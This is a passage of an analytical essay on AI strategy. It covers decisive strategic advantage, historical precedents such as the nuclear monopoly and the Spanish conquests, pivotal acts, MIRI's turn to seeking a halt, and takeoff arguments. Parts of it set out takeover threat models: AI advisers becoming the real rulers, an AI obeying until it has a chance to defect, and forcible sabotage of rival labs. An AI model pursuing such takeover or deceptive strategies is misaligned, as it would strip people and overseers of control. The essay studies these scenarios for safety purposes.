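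Pimpale adds political will because he thinks a weapon that an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as a decisive advantage. For example, he thinks a terrorist group might find it acceptable to use an engineered disease that kills 99% of humanity and spares a few people who are immune, while a democracy would not. The same disease could therefore give the terrorists a decisive advantage but not the democracy.

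Pimpale's definition doesn't require a war. If a group of countries ran a joint AI project under a treaty with severe punishments for defectors, he would say that the project's leaders collectively had a decisive strategic advantage. A state with a weapon it could safely reveal might also get its way by threats alone. He is more worried about weapons that work only while they are secret, such as a drone swarm hidden from the government, because the holder can benefit from them only by using them.

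Including political will makes the definition more useful for predicting what an actor will do, but less useful for deciding whom to trust with power, since an election or coup can change a country's intentions in a day. Under Bostrom's definition, a peaceful government with overwhelming power already has a decisive strategic advantage, and its successor inherits it. Under Pimpale's, the country could gain the advantage on the day a new leader willing to use that power takes office, even if its capabilities haven't changed. Bostrom's definition therefore lets people recognize the risk of such a successor earlier.

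Pimpale's standard is closer to what the strategy needs, because the strategy is meant to stop other people from building dangerous AI. But the holder could meet that standard while letting its rivals develop AI weaker than its own, and one of those weaker systems could still cause a catastrophe. To end the acute risk period, the holder would have to stop its rivals from building any AI capable of causing a catastrophe, even one much weaker than its own.

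### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Its arsenal was small for most of that time. According to declassified US government figures, the year-end stockpile was 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

Some prominent people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The mathematician John von Neumann expected war with the Soviet Union sooner or later and wanted the United States to strike first. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* repeats a remark often attributed to him: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, also supported preventive war at times. According to Pimpale, the idea had supporters among senior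 officers into the 1950s but never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, president from 1953, was appalled by the number of people such a war would kill and said there weren't enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets.

In 1946 the American government proposed a peaceful alternative, the Baruch Plan. An international agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology, including America's own. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none could block its own punishment for breaking the rules. Dialogue Review attributes the plan's failure to Stalin's realization that countries friendly to the United States could easily outvote him. Mutual distrust and half-hearted support in Washington also contributed.

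The Baruch agency would have been at most an incomplete singleton. It might have stopped any country from building a bomb in secret, but it would not have set taxes or drawn borders. That limited power might still have prevented the nuclear arms race. The Baruch Plan also shows that the holder of a temporary advantage can offer to give it up in exchange for lasting controls, though the other side has to believe the offer is fair.

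People disagree about whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage while it alone had nuclear weapons. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks it probably did, and could have stopped the Soviet Union from developing the bomb. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* goes further, calling an American attack before the Soviets had the bomb an automatic win. One participant in Grace's reading group doubted this, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. It also had a good air force and air defences in 1945, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. A commenter on *Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* also thinks that dozens of early atomic bombs gave no overwhelming advantage over conventional armies.

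The stockpile figures support the doubters, at least for the first three years. With 13 bombs, the United States could have devastated several cities, but it would then have had to occupy or inspect the Soviet Union, the largest country in the world, to keep it from building a bomb. The atomic bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people in Hiroshima. If every bomb had killed as many, 13 bombs would have killed fewer than two million people, but the 170 bombs in the 1949 stockpile would have killed between 12 and 24 million, which is above the common threshold of ten million deaths for a global catastrophe. So the United States probably acquired a major strategic advantage, in Sotala's sense, at about the time it lost its monopoly, and it is doubtful that it ever had a decisive one.

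The answer is simpler under Pimpale's definition because the political will was missing, though even that isn't obvious. American leaders had used two atomic bombs on cities in August 1945, and a worse crisis over Berlin in 1948 might have persuaded them to use more. Their lack of will is much easier to assert now that we know they held back.

### The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires

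In the nuclear case, a country had a powerful new weapon but did not dominate the world. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, examines conquests that succeeded even though the conquerors' advantage seemed modest. He suggests that an AI might therefore be able to take over with much less than godlike technology.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital. Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When a larger Spanish force arrived to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520, but he returned the next year and captured it.

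Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached Inca territory in 1532. He arranged a peaceful meeting with the emperor, ambushed him, and gave orders to the empire through him. He later killed the emperor and ruled through puppets. One puppet, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. The Spanish didn't gain complete control until 1572.

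Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain all this. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the Spanish also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised in earlier conquests while their opponents had never met anyone like them.

Critics such as Matthew Barnett replied that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, and the Incas, unlike the Spanish, had no immunity. It killed the emperor around 1526 and then his heir, and two of his other sons fought a civil war that was just ending when the Spanish arrived. They also pointed to Africa, where diseases such as malaria killed European invaders. Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century, even though many African states had no better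 technology than the Aztecs or Incas.

The dispute is partly about how much strength a state loses when most of its people die. Even after losing 90% of their population, the Incas would have vastly outnumbered Pizarro's force, so if an empire's strength fell only in proportion to its population, his victory would still need explaining. But a state may lose far more than 90% of its strength if its army has lost its commanders and nobody is tending the crops. The order of events supports Kokotajlo in Mexico, where Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found allies before smallpox spread, but it supports his critics in Peru, where the civil war that Pizarro exploited began with an epidemic.

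Kokotajlo first concluded that small forces can do this at least "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. His best evidence against the disease explanation is a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers and no help from an epidemic. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. However, Afonso wanted ports and left the region's great empires standing, so his success is weak evidence that a small force could conquer an empire, let alone the world.

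Local allies are a bigger problem for the idea that a few hundred men defeated millions. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault on the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo accepts that Cortés relied on local allies and thinks an AI could do the same. He imagines a war between groups of humans in which the winning side relies on AI advisers, who become the real rulers by the end.

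None of this gave Spain a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, since in 1521 it could not have conquered China or the Ottoman Empire. The conquests are better evidence that a large advantage is hard to recognize from outside. An observer who counted soldiers and cannons in 1519 would have given Cortés no chance, because his most important advantage was that so many people, most of whom he had not yet met, hated the Aztecs. An AI company or government that judged a rival only by its weapons could make the same mistake.

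Cortés's allies misjudged him as well. They had supplied nearly all of his army, but after the victory the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

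## The argument for ending the period with a single act

A developer with enough power to dominate the world would still have to decide how to use that power. The best-known answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000. He argues that the developer should use its AI for one very large task that stops anyone else from destroying the world, and leave humanity's other big decisions for later. He calls such a task a pivotal act.

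### What counts as a pivotal act

*Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's entry in the encyclopedia Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He asks people not to stretch this definition. A paper on driverless trucks would not qualify, even if someone argued that it helps to prevent an AI catastrophe because unemployed drivers slow the economy, which makes countries more hostile and leads to arms races. The paper might have some tiny effect on the far future, but the danger would be the same the day after it came out. Curing cancer would not qualify either, however many lives it saved.

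The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but would change the game little.

One of Arbital's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do about 27 years of thinking a day. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would work much faster than their careless rivals.

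Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, uses the term more narrowly, for an act that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. The fast researchers would not count under this definition until they found a way to stop everyone else. Most of the debate uses this narrower meaning. According to the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, most people seem to have learned the term from context around 2021 without reading the entry.

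### Burning the world's AI chips

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train and run most advanced AI. He imagines an AI designing microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU they find.

Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate this. The machines would have to navigate a complicated world full of people and things they must not harm, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He also thinks every act strong enough to work is politically unacceptable, so he chose one he could honestly disown when people were outraged. He says he has another act in mind, which he thinks would make the AI easier to align but be just as unacceptable, and he hasn't disclosed what it is.

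He offers the example as a mild overestimate of the power needed. An engineer who doesn't know exactly which trucks will cross a bridge can still test it with a load slightly heavier than any of them. Similarly, Yudkowsky asks whether a proposed alignment method would work on an AI that could shut down all the world's GPUs. If a company could reliably align a chatbot that writes well-informed posts about the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky would say that the chatbot is nice to have, but that another company would still destroy the world six months later.

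Nobody else can check the estimate, because the example is only a stand-in for the act he has in mind. If that act takes far less power than melting every chip, the alignment problem may be easier than the example suggests. The example could also understate the power needed, because factories would make new chips, and someone would have to keep destroying them or stop the factories too.

### Minimal aligned AGI and the strawberry task

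The AI used for the act would be MIRI's minimal aligned AGI, which has only the abilities it needs. For example, an AI that designs a new kind of machine might not need to understand politics or model its human operators. MIRI expects even a system this limited to be very hard to align.

To illustrate the difficulty, Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate and then do nothing else. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry that precisely, so the AI would have to invent new biotechnology. The task raises no deep moral questions, so developers would only have to get a very capable AI to pursue the goal they chose, without wrecking anything along the way, and then stop. Yudkowsky thinks getting an AI to do this is most of the alignment problem.

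The other extreme is an AI that looks after humanity's whole future. Yudkowsky proposes giving it the goal of coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more the people they wished to be. Rob Bensinger of MIRI considers the strawberry task vastly easier than this, and about as hard as a pivotal act. He has said that if people knew how to do the strawberry task safely, humanity's chance of surviving and flourishing would be at least 10%. People would still have to build the AI and use it in time.

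The strawberry task is an odd test of alignment, as some of Yudkowsky's readers have pointed out. About 1.8 people die every second, so an AI that cared about people might refuse to stand idle after finishing the strawberries. An AI that cared about nobody could find the test easier to pass. What "nothing else" allows is also unclear, since the AI must get the atoms for the second strawberry from somewhere. These are problems with the illustration, but a developer could still want an AI that does one hard thing and stops.

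### The premises

Yudkowsky and MIRI's case for a pivotal act rests on five premises:

1. Dangerous AI will spread to many actors.
2. At least one of them will be careless, and one is enough.
3. Persuasion and ordinary regulation will not stop all of them in time.
4. Only powerful AI can supply the means to stop them in time.
5. An AI limited to one task is easier to align than an AI entrusted with the whole future.

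If all five are true, the first careful developer should build an AI for one task and use it before others catch up.

### How far dangerous AI will spread

Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are widely available and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. Elsewhere he has estimated the time before too many actors have dangerous AI at three months to two years.

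This is plausible given how small Amodei thinks today's leads are. But those are leads in ordinary commercial progress, and they might widen if AI began to speed up its own development.

Dangerous AI would also spread more slowly if building it took enormous data centres, because few organizations own any and governments know where they are. Yudkowsky answers that better chips and methods will let weaker and weaker actors build it, and that the powerful actors could only delay this by all holding back. The one exception he allows is a complete, worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. He mentions this only in passing in *AGI Ruin*, but MIRI later made it the basis of its strategy.

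### Whether one careless developer is enough

The more developers can build dangerous AI, the less likely it is that all of them will be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, six developers can build it and each has an 80% chance of being careful enough. The chance that all six are careful is 0.8^6, or about 26%. If each has a 99% chance, it rises to about 94%, but with a hundred such developers it falls to about 37%.

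One reason for optimism is that developers have their own reasons to want aligned systems. A critic in the discussion of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* expects this pressure to grow as AI becomes more powerful, since aligned systems perform better, but doesn't think it will be enough. The pressure probably works best on faults that customers can see, such as ignoring instructions, because these lose the company business. An AI that follows instructions only until it has a good opportunity to do otherwise may not lose the company any business for a while.

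People might also survive a careless developer if a safe AI was there to protect them. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued against this strategy in two posts. A commenter on the first, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), suggested that the leading project could use its AI to produce vaccines against new viruses, shut down any AI that attacked people, and help rivals reach agreements. The leader might also grow its advantage peacefully. The commenter accepted that attacking is often easier than defending, and that a cautious project might spend so much time on safety that it lost its lead.

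Critch agrees that one of the other projects would probably cause human extinction if the world let them all keep running, but he disagrees about who should stop them.

### Persuasion, regulation and Critch's pivotal process

By 2022 Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with safe AGI should forcibly shut down the rest. The methods he described included hacking into rivals' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, and demonstrating a frightening weapon and then making threats. He was relieved that the successful companies did not seem to hold this view.

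Critch thinks supporters of a single act wrongly assume that the company developing AGI has to do everything itself. On the way to AGI, the company will probably develop other abilities that astonish people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. Critch doesn't object to humanity having devices that could destroy the hardware of an out-of-control AI in an emergency, only to AI companies planning to build them.

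The plan would also do harm long before anyone carried it out. Other institutions would be reluctant to work with a company that intended to attack its competitors. Its own employees might come to suspect one another of not being committed enough. When employees left, they would take news of the plan with them. Rival companies, fearing for their property and perhaps their safety, would then race harder and take more risks. If the company got a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before its rivals could defend themselves. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) adds that a chief executive would have reason to be nervous about employees who are willing to break into other companies for the greater good, because they might also decide that the greater good required stealing the AI.

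The usual reply is that the outsiders won't listen. One commenter on Critch's first post pointed out that calling this the United Nations' job does no good if you can't persuade the United Nations to care. People who favour pivotal acts mostly accept that unilateral force has terrible downsides, but they are more pessimistic than Critch about the alternatives.

Later events offer some support to both sides. By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for shared limits on AI, as Critch might have hoped. But according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), US Senator Bernie Sanders told a public forum in April 2026 that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the existential threat from AI.

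In his second post, Critch says he would prefer a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions bring about a large change in humanity's direction in stages. His example is an "AI immune system", made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and various governments installed them on their own territory. Critch thinks a pivotal process is safer and more practical to attempt than a pivotal act, though he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

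Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are.

A process can be as coercive as a single act. If ten governments install the devices and an eleventh refuses, the ten have to persuade it, force it or accept a gap in coverage. But people can stop a process after the first stage if they find that stage was a mistake, and each government can refuse to do its part, whereas nobody could call off a swarm of chip-melting machines halfway through if voters changed their minds.

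The bigger worry about a process is that it could take too long. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb. If Yudkowsky's estimate of three months to two years is right, a process that began only after someone had built AGI would almost certainly be too late. The process would have to start years earlier, when the evidence of danger was weaker.

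### Whether success needs a decisive event

The critic who expects developers to want alignment also thinks people should stop using the term "pivotal act". In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, this critic argued that the term draws an artificial line between actions that save the world and actions that don't, and tempts people to invent heroic plans. A nuclear power plant is safe mostly because its designers worked on many parts and added layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to another. A commando team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody would base reactor safety on that. The world might similarly become safe from AI without any event that looked important at the time.

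Bensinger answered that AGI is a new kind of event, and that relying on general rules about complex systems can get you killed if your case is an exception. He thinks AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads to a good future without major deliberate actions. He also thinks concrete plans look harder than vague ones because people can see what is wrong with a concrete plan.

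Layers of protection can add up. If five independent safeguards each stopped 70% of attempts to cause a catastrophe, only about one attempt in 400 would get past all five. But the safeguards might not be independent, because a superintelligence, unlike a reactor, might look for ways around them and find a weakness that all five shared. The critic has shown that people shouldn't assume success will come from one decisive event, but no one has yet shown that a particular collection of smaller measures would be enough. Another participant in the discussion noted that many helpful-sounding plans would leave humanity in the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them.

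### Why the act would need powerful AI

Yudkowsky is sure that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act. Stopping every other AGI project takes a lot of power. If people could do it with their current abilities, they wouldn't need to wait for AI, but their opponents have roughly the same abilities and don't want to stop.

That last point shows that the obstacle is partly political. The US government doesn't need a superintelligence to close a data centre in Virginia, because it could send the police. It would need much more power to close one in a country determined to keep it open. A commenter on Critch's first post described this as a trade-off between political support and special technology, where someone with an unlimited amount of either could do without the other. Any realistic plan would use some of both, so a broad coalition of governments might succeed with much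 weaker AI than a lone company would need.

A lone actor would need far more capability to carry out a pivotal act by hacking than ordinary sabotage has required. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked one kind of equipment, the centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. One critic of pivotal acts estimates that it destroyed only about 10% of them, even though its makers knew exactly what they were attacking. A pivotal act by hacking would have to reach every capable rival, including any with disconnected spare chips in a warehouse.

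A powerful AI might do better, but its operators would have trouble checking its plan. Yudkowsky points out that they need the AI because it knows things about the world that they don't, which also means they can't work out everything the plan would do. They also couldn't practise the way a chess program does, by losing a million games in training, because other people would notice the first failed attempt to destroy all their chips.

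Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no weak pivotal acts, and this is his main reason for not wanting anyone to attempt a pivotal act alone. Yudkowsky concludes from the same premise that developers must learn to align a very dangerous system, which Critch thinks no single developer should have to do. Both conclusions are consistent with the premise.

### Kosoy's doubt about the limited task

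Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubts that copying a strawberry is a safer task for an AI than running the future. She thinks that what an agent wants, its utility function, is a natural concept that probably has a fairly short mathematical description. An AI could then have the goal of finding out what people want and doing that. But "copy this strawberry without undesirable side effects" has no such description, because the meaning of "undesirable" depends on a great many facts about what people value.

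Yudkowsky replied that people would hardly need his proposal if humans had a utility function and anyone knew what it was. In practice, developers would have to collect evidence about human preferences while their AI was still too weak to be dangerous, then rely on that evidence when a much more powerful AI considered options no one had thought of. The people giving the AI feedback could also be fooled. He considers this much harder than training an AI to accept correction.

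Kosoy thinks it is difficult but probably possible. In her approach, the AI works out which "programs" the physical universe was running before anyone turned the AI on, identifies the ones that behave like agents, and infers their goals. The AI couldn't change these goals by deceiving people or taking them apart, because the goals are facts about the past. She accepts that it is hard to define which programs the universe is running and which of them are agents.

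Bensinger granted that the limited task might not be easier in principle. His main argument was that it is unrealistic to expect anyone to align an AI with all of humanity's values within a few months or years of learning to build AGI, so humanity needs something more modest to hold off disaster while it works on the rest. He also feared that a nearly correct version of human values could produce enormous suffering. Kosoy doubted that this was very likely.

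He hoped developers could avoid the side-effect problem by restricting what the AI thinks about, for instance to one small volume of space. It would build its machine there and never consider the people outside. But another commenter pointed out that an AI can have side effects on things it never thinks about. Very fast construction in a one-metre cube might give off enough waste heat to devastate the surroundings. Bensinger suggested keeping the AI only slightly superhuman, putting the cube in Antarctica or on the Moon, and watching for toxic waste. He acknowledged that he didn't know what research would let developers restrict an AI's thoughts this way.

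Kosoy has shown that a short instruction can express a complicated goal, but not that the ambitious goal is easier. Even if the limited task is easier, it may not be easy enough. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI that accepts correction looked less unworkable than one that embodies all our values, but still lethally unworkable. He also thinks abilities are hard to keep separate. An AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and an AI that can invent machines to melt chips can probably invent machines to kill people.

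### Does a pivotal act require a decisive strategic advantage?

A pivotal act requires only a narrow capability, in the sense that someone could destroy chips everywhere without being able to govern anyone. A group that released Yudkowsky's machines might have no army and no way to collect taxes, and would be far from complete world domination.

However, many governments would regard the destruction of their chips as an act of war, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Governments could also start building chips again. To end the acute risk period for good, the group would have to protect itself and keep preventing new AI projects for years. Being able to do that is very close to having a decisive strategic advantage under Pimpale's definition. The group's AI might also give it one under Bostrom's definition, if the abilities that destroyed the chips could also disable armies.

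Some versions of the plan try to avoid force. One supporter, who now prefers international agreements, imagined using an aligned AGI to create fast-running copies of human researchers. The copies would build an AI that shared human values and could honestly persuade the world to step back from danger. This would require quick work and a long lead over other developers, but no attack on anyone. But if a careless developer were about to destroy the world before the persuasion succeeded, the copies or their AI would still have to stop that developer.

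A critic told Bensinger that his real aim was an AI that could take over the world without killing anyone. Bensinger thought the phrase was misleading because past conquerors weren't trying to prevent everyone's death, and because a future with advanced AI would have more than enough resources for everyone, whoever performed the act. That may be a good answer to someone who already trusts the group that performed the act and agrees with it about the danger, but a foreign government that had just lost its chips would have only the group's word that the group intended to stop there.

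The less others consent to the act, the closer whoever carries it out must come to dominating the world. If all the major governments agreed to shut down their own AI projects, none of them would need a decisive strategic advantage, although together they would have something like one over everyone else.

### How MIRI came to seek a halt

MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In the same statement, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained a further change of strategy.

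In 2017, MIRI published its eight steps and began a new research push. The push aimed partly to find a way to build AI that people could align, without relying on the methods developers use to train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In comments on MIRI (2025), an employee gave the personal view that a push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

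So when Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in 2022, he was no longer describing a plan that MIRI expected to carry out. He argued that someone had to perform a pivotal act, but that nobody was on course to align an AI that could do it.

In 2023, MIRI shifted its main objective to an international halt. It gave two reasons. First, it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers predicted AGI within ten years. Second, the public and politicians were more willing to listen than MIRI had thought. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was *TIME* magazine's most visited page for a week, and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI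 still considered its policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of.

In terms of the five premises, MIRI became somewhat less sure that regulation would fail and more sure that no one would align even a limited AI in time. It did not say it now agreed with Critch that planning a pivotal act breeds distrust. It still aimed to end the acute risk period, and suggested that humanity might now take on a "megaproject" to do so. If governments weren't ready for a halt, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

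Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from major regulation within the next one to three years. Almost three years later, governments have not agreed to a halt, so she was right to doubt that one would come quickly, but the companies haven't halted either.

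MIRI (2025) described its newer work as raising an alarm about the race to superintelligence, though it still supports a little alignment research of its own. By June 2026 its position had hardened. It reported that, of four ways of governing AI its researchers had compared, a halt was the only one without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) proposed terms for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and accepted that the political will doesn't yet exist. In October, MIRI updated a memo collecting Chinese statements that MIRI interprets as signs of willingness to cooperate. Making such statements is much easier than closing data centres, but they are at least some evidence against the assumption that China would never negotiate.

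A halt would also have to end, and MIRI admits that regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to continue. Soares and Yudkowsky think people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't try to align superintelligence at all. They would use the halt to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts had already included this kind of enhancement.

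## Whether a lead in AI can grow into a decisive advantage

Unlike a halt, a strategy of winning the AI race requires a lead that rivals cannot close, but leads in AI today last only months. Whether such a short lead can grow into a decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast AI improves near and beyond human level, and on how quickly others can copy the leader.

### Bostrom's front-runner argument

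In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the front-runner's lead with the length of the takeoff. In past technology races, according to Grace's summary of his chapter, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of a few months would be enough if takeoff lasted a week, but even a lead of a few years would matter little if it lasted thirty years.

A rival that starts its own takeoff before the leader finishes could still end up hopelessly behind. Suppose an AI system's ability first doubles after eight weeks, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After 12 weeks, a rival four weeks behind has half the leader's ability. Less than four weeks later, the leader has completed its sixth doubling and the rival has not yet completed its second, so the leader is more than 16 times as capable.

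Diffusion works against the leader, because a rival can skip some of the work if the leader's researchers publish their methods or move to other companies. Bostrom also considers factors that would help the leader, such as AI staff that never defect. Large human organizations struggle to keep secrets and prevent internal revolts, but a project run mostly by loyal AI might not.

Grace points out that AI systems could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if thousands of unrelated owners used them for their own purposes. New technologies are usually spread among many owners in this way.

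### Christiano's doubt

In a guest section of Grace's post, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world. He argued that a small group with a better technology usually still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and that it has good reason to sell the technology, which is more useful when more people use it. In a war the group might keep the technology to itself, but Christiano expected coalitions to form and share what they knew until only a handful of factions were left. He therefore thought that anyone predicting a decisive advantage had to explain why AI would be an exception. The main explanation he found in Bostrom was a sudden jump in productivity, which he considered possible but unlikely.

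The economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, gave a reason to agree. He had never seen choosing one reasonable overall design over another make a huge difference. Getting many details right mattered more, and a project is unlikely to get them all right at once.

A bigger project needs a smaller gain. A project with a budget of $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold increase to reach the same $10 trillion. A budget of $100 billion seemed fanciful in 2014, but Anthropic raised most of that amount in its November 2026 share listing alone.

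A participant called diegocaleiro, who suggested theft and control of the armies, also told Christiano that a singleton might need only enough power to stop competition from wiping out things people value, such as art and happiness. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure what such a limited singleton would mean. Diegocaleiro added that an AI might steal by taking over a company's accounts, signature and brand, in effect becoming the company, or by wrecking its opponents' ability to work together, much as the Italian mafia corrupted the police.

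Christiano accepted another possibility, that the relative value of resources could change suddenly. If skill at AI research became by far the most valuable resource in the world, a company that had owned 0.01% of the world's resources might now own 90%. This would matter only if the change came as a surprise, since otherwise others would buy or build their own share in time. Record investment in AI companies suggests that the change would now be much less of a surprise.

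### Kokotajlo's case for a slow takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to reach Bostrom's conclusion from Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Even accepting that forecast, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI would be able to take over the world.

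Kokotajlo's argument starts with the advantage that technological leads gave in the past. In the Elo system used to rate chess players, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910. Similarly, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concludes that in the industrial era a 30-year lead was often enough to beat everyone else. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would.

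He presents this as an argument by analogy and says he isn't a historian. A country with a 90% chance of winning a war may also be unable to govern the losers. The American planners who considered attacking the Soviet Union would have faced this problem after a victory.

Kokotajlo then explains how a project could get so far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Each project can publish a discovery or keep it secret, and everyone can build on what others publish. For example, there might be 1,000 published discoveries, while the leader has 50 secret ones and ten rivals have 40 each. The rivals have 400 secrets between them, but each can use only its own, so the leader can build on 1,050 discoveries and each rival on 1,040. This helps the leader make its next discovery slightly sooner.

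Kokotajlo expects AI companies to keep their secrets long enough to turn a lead into a decisive advantage. People would still leak and spy at roughly their old speed, and even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its bomb four years after the United States. Companies also wouldn't have to sell their best technology immediately, because investors let some of them lose money for years. Britain's laws to keep its industrial methods at home failed because people smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but Kokotajlo argues that a whole economy leaks much more than a single project.

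Whether faster progress widens a lead depends on how quickly discoveries leak to rivals. Suppose a company is three months ahead when AI progress becomes ten times faster. If rivals still need three months to catch up, the company's lead now equals 30 months of progress at the old rate. But if imitation and theft also become ten times faster, rivals can copy in nine days a discovery that used to take them three months. In nine days the field makes three months of progress at the old rate, so the leader is no further ahead than before.

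### The mistake he found

Within months, Kokotajlo found an error that his critics had missed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

Suppose the field produces one important idea a month, and the leader is three months ahead because it has three ideas that nobody else has. If the field speeds up to ten ideas a month, the others need nine days to find those three, even without stealing them. To stay three months ahead, the leader would need 30 secret ideas.

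Kokotajlo compares competing AI projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project relies on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars at once, so that the second car speeds up before it reaches the place where the first one did. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

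So leads shorten automatically when progress speeds up, unless the leader produces much of that progress itself. Kokotajlo came to think that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. In the comments, he said the corrected argument nearly reversed his original conclusion.

He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, and guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. There is no evidence for that particular figure, but one of the three large American contenders could plausibly have such a share if most important research happened inside AI companies. He also thought a company might take control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying instead of fighting it. Christiano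 agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, and doubted only that a smaller organization could.

One commenter asked whether power depends on ideas rather than time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, part of the original argument could still hold. A weapon based on 30 secret ideas may beat one based on none, even if the enemy will soon catch up. But someone has to build the weapon first, and few armies could equip themselves in nine days.

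### How long leads last now

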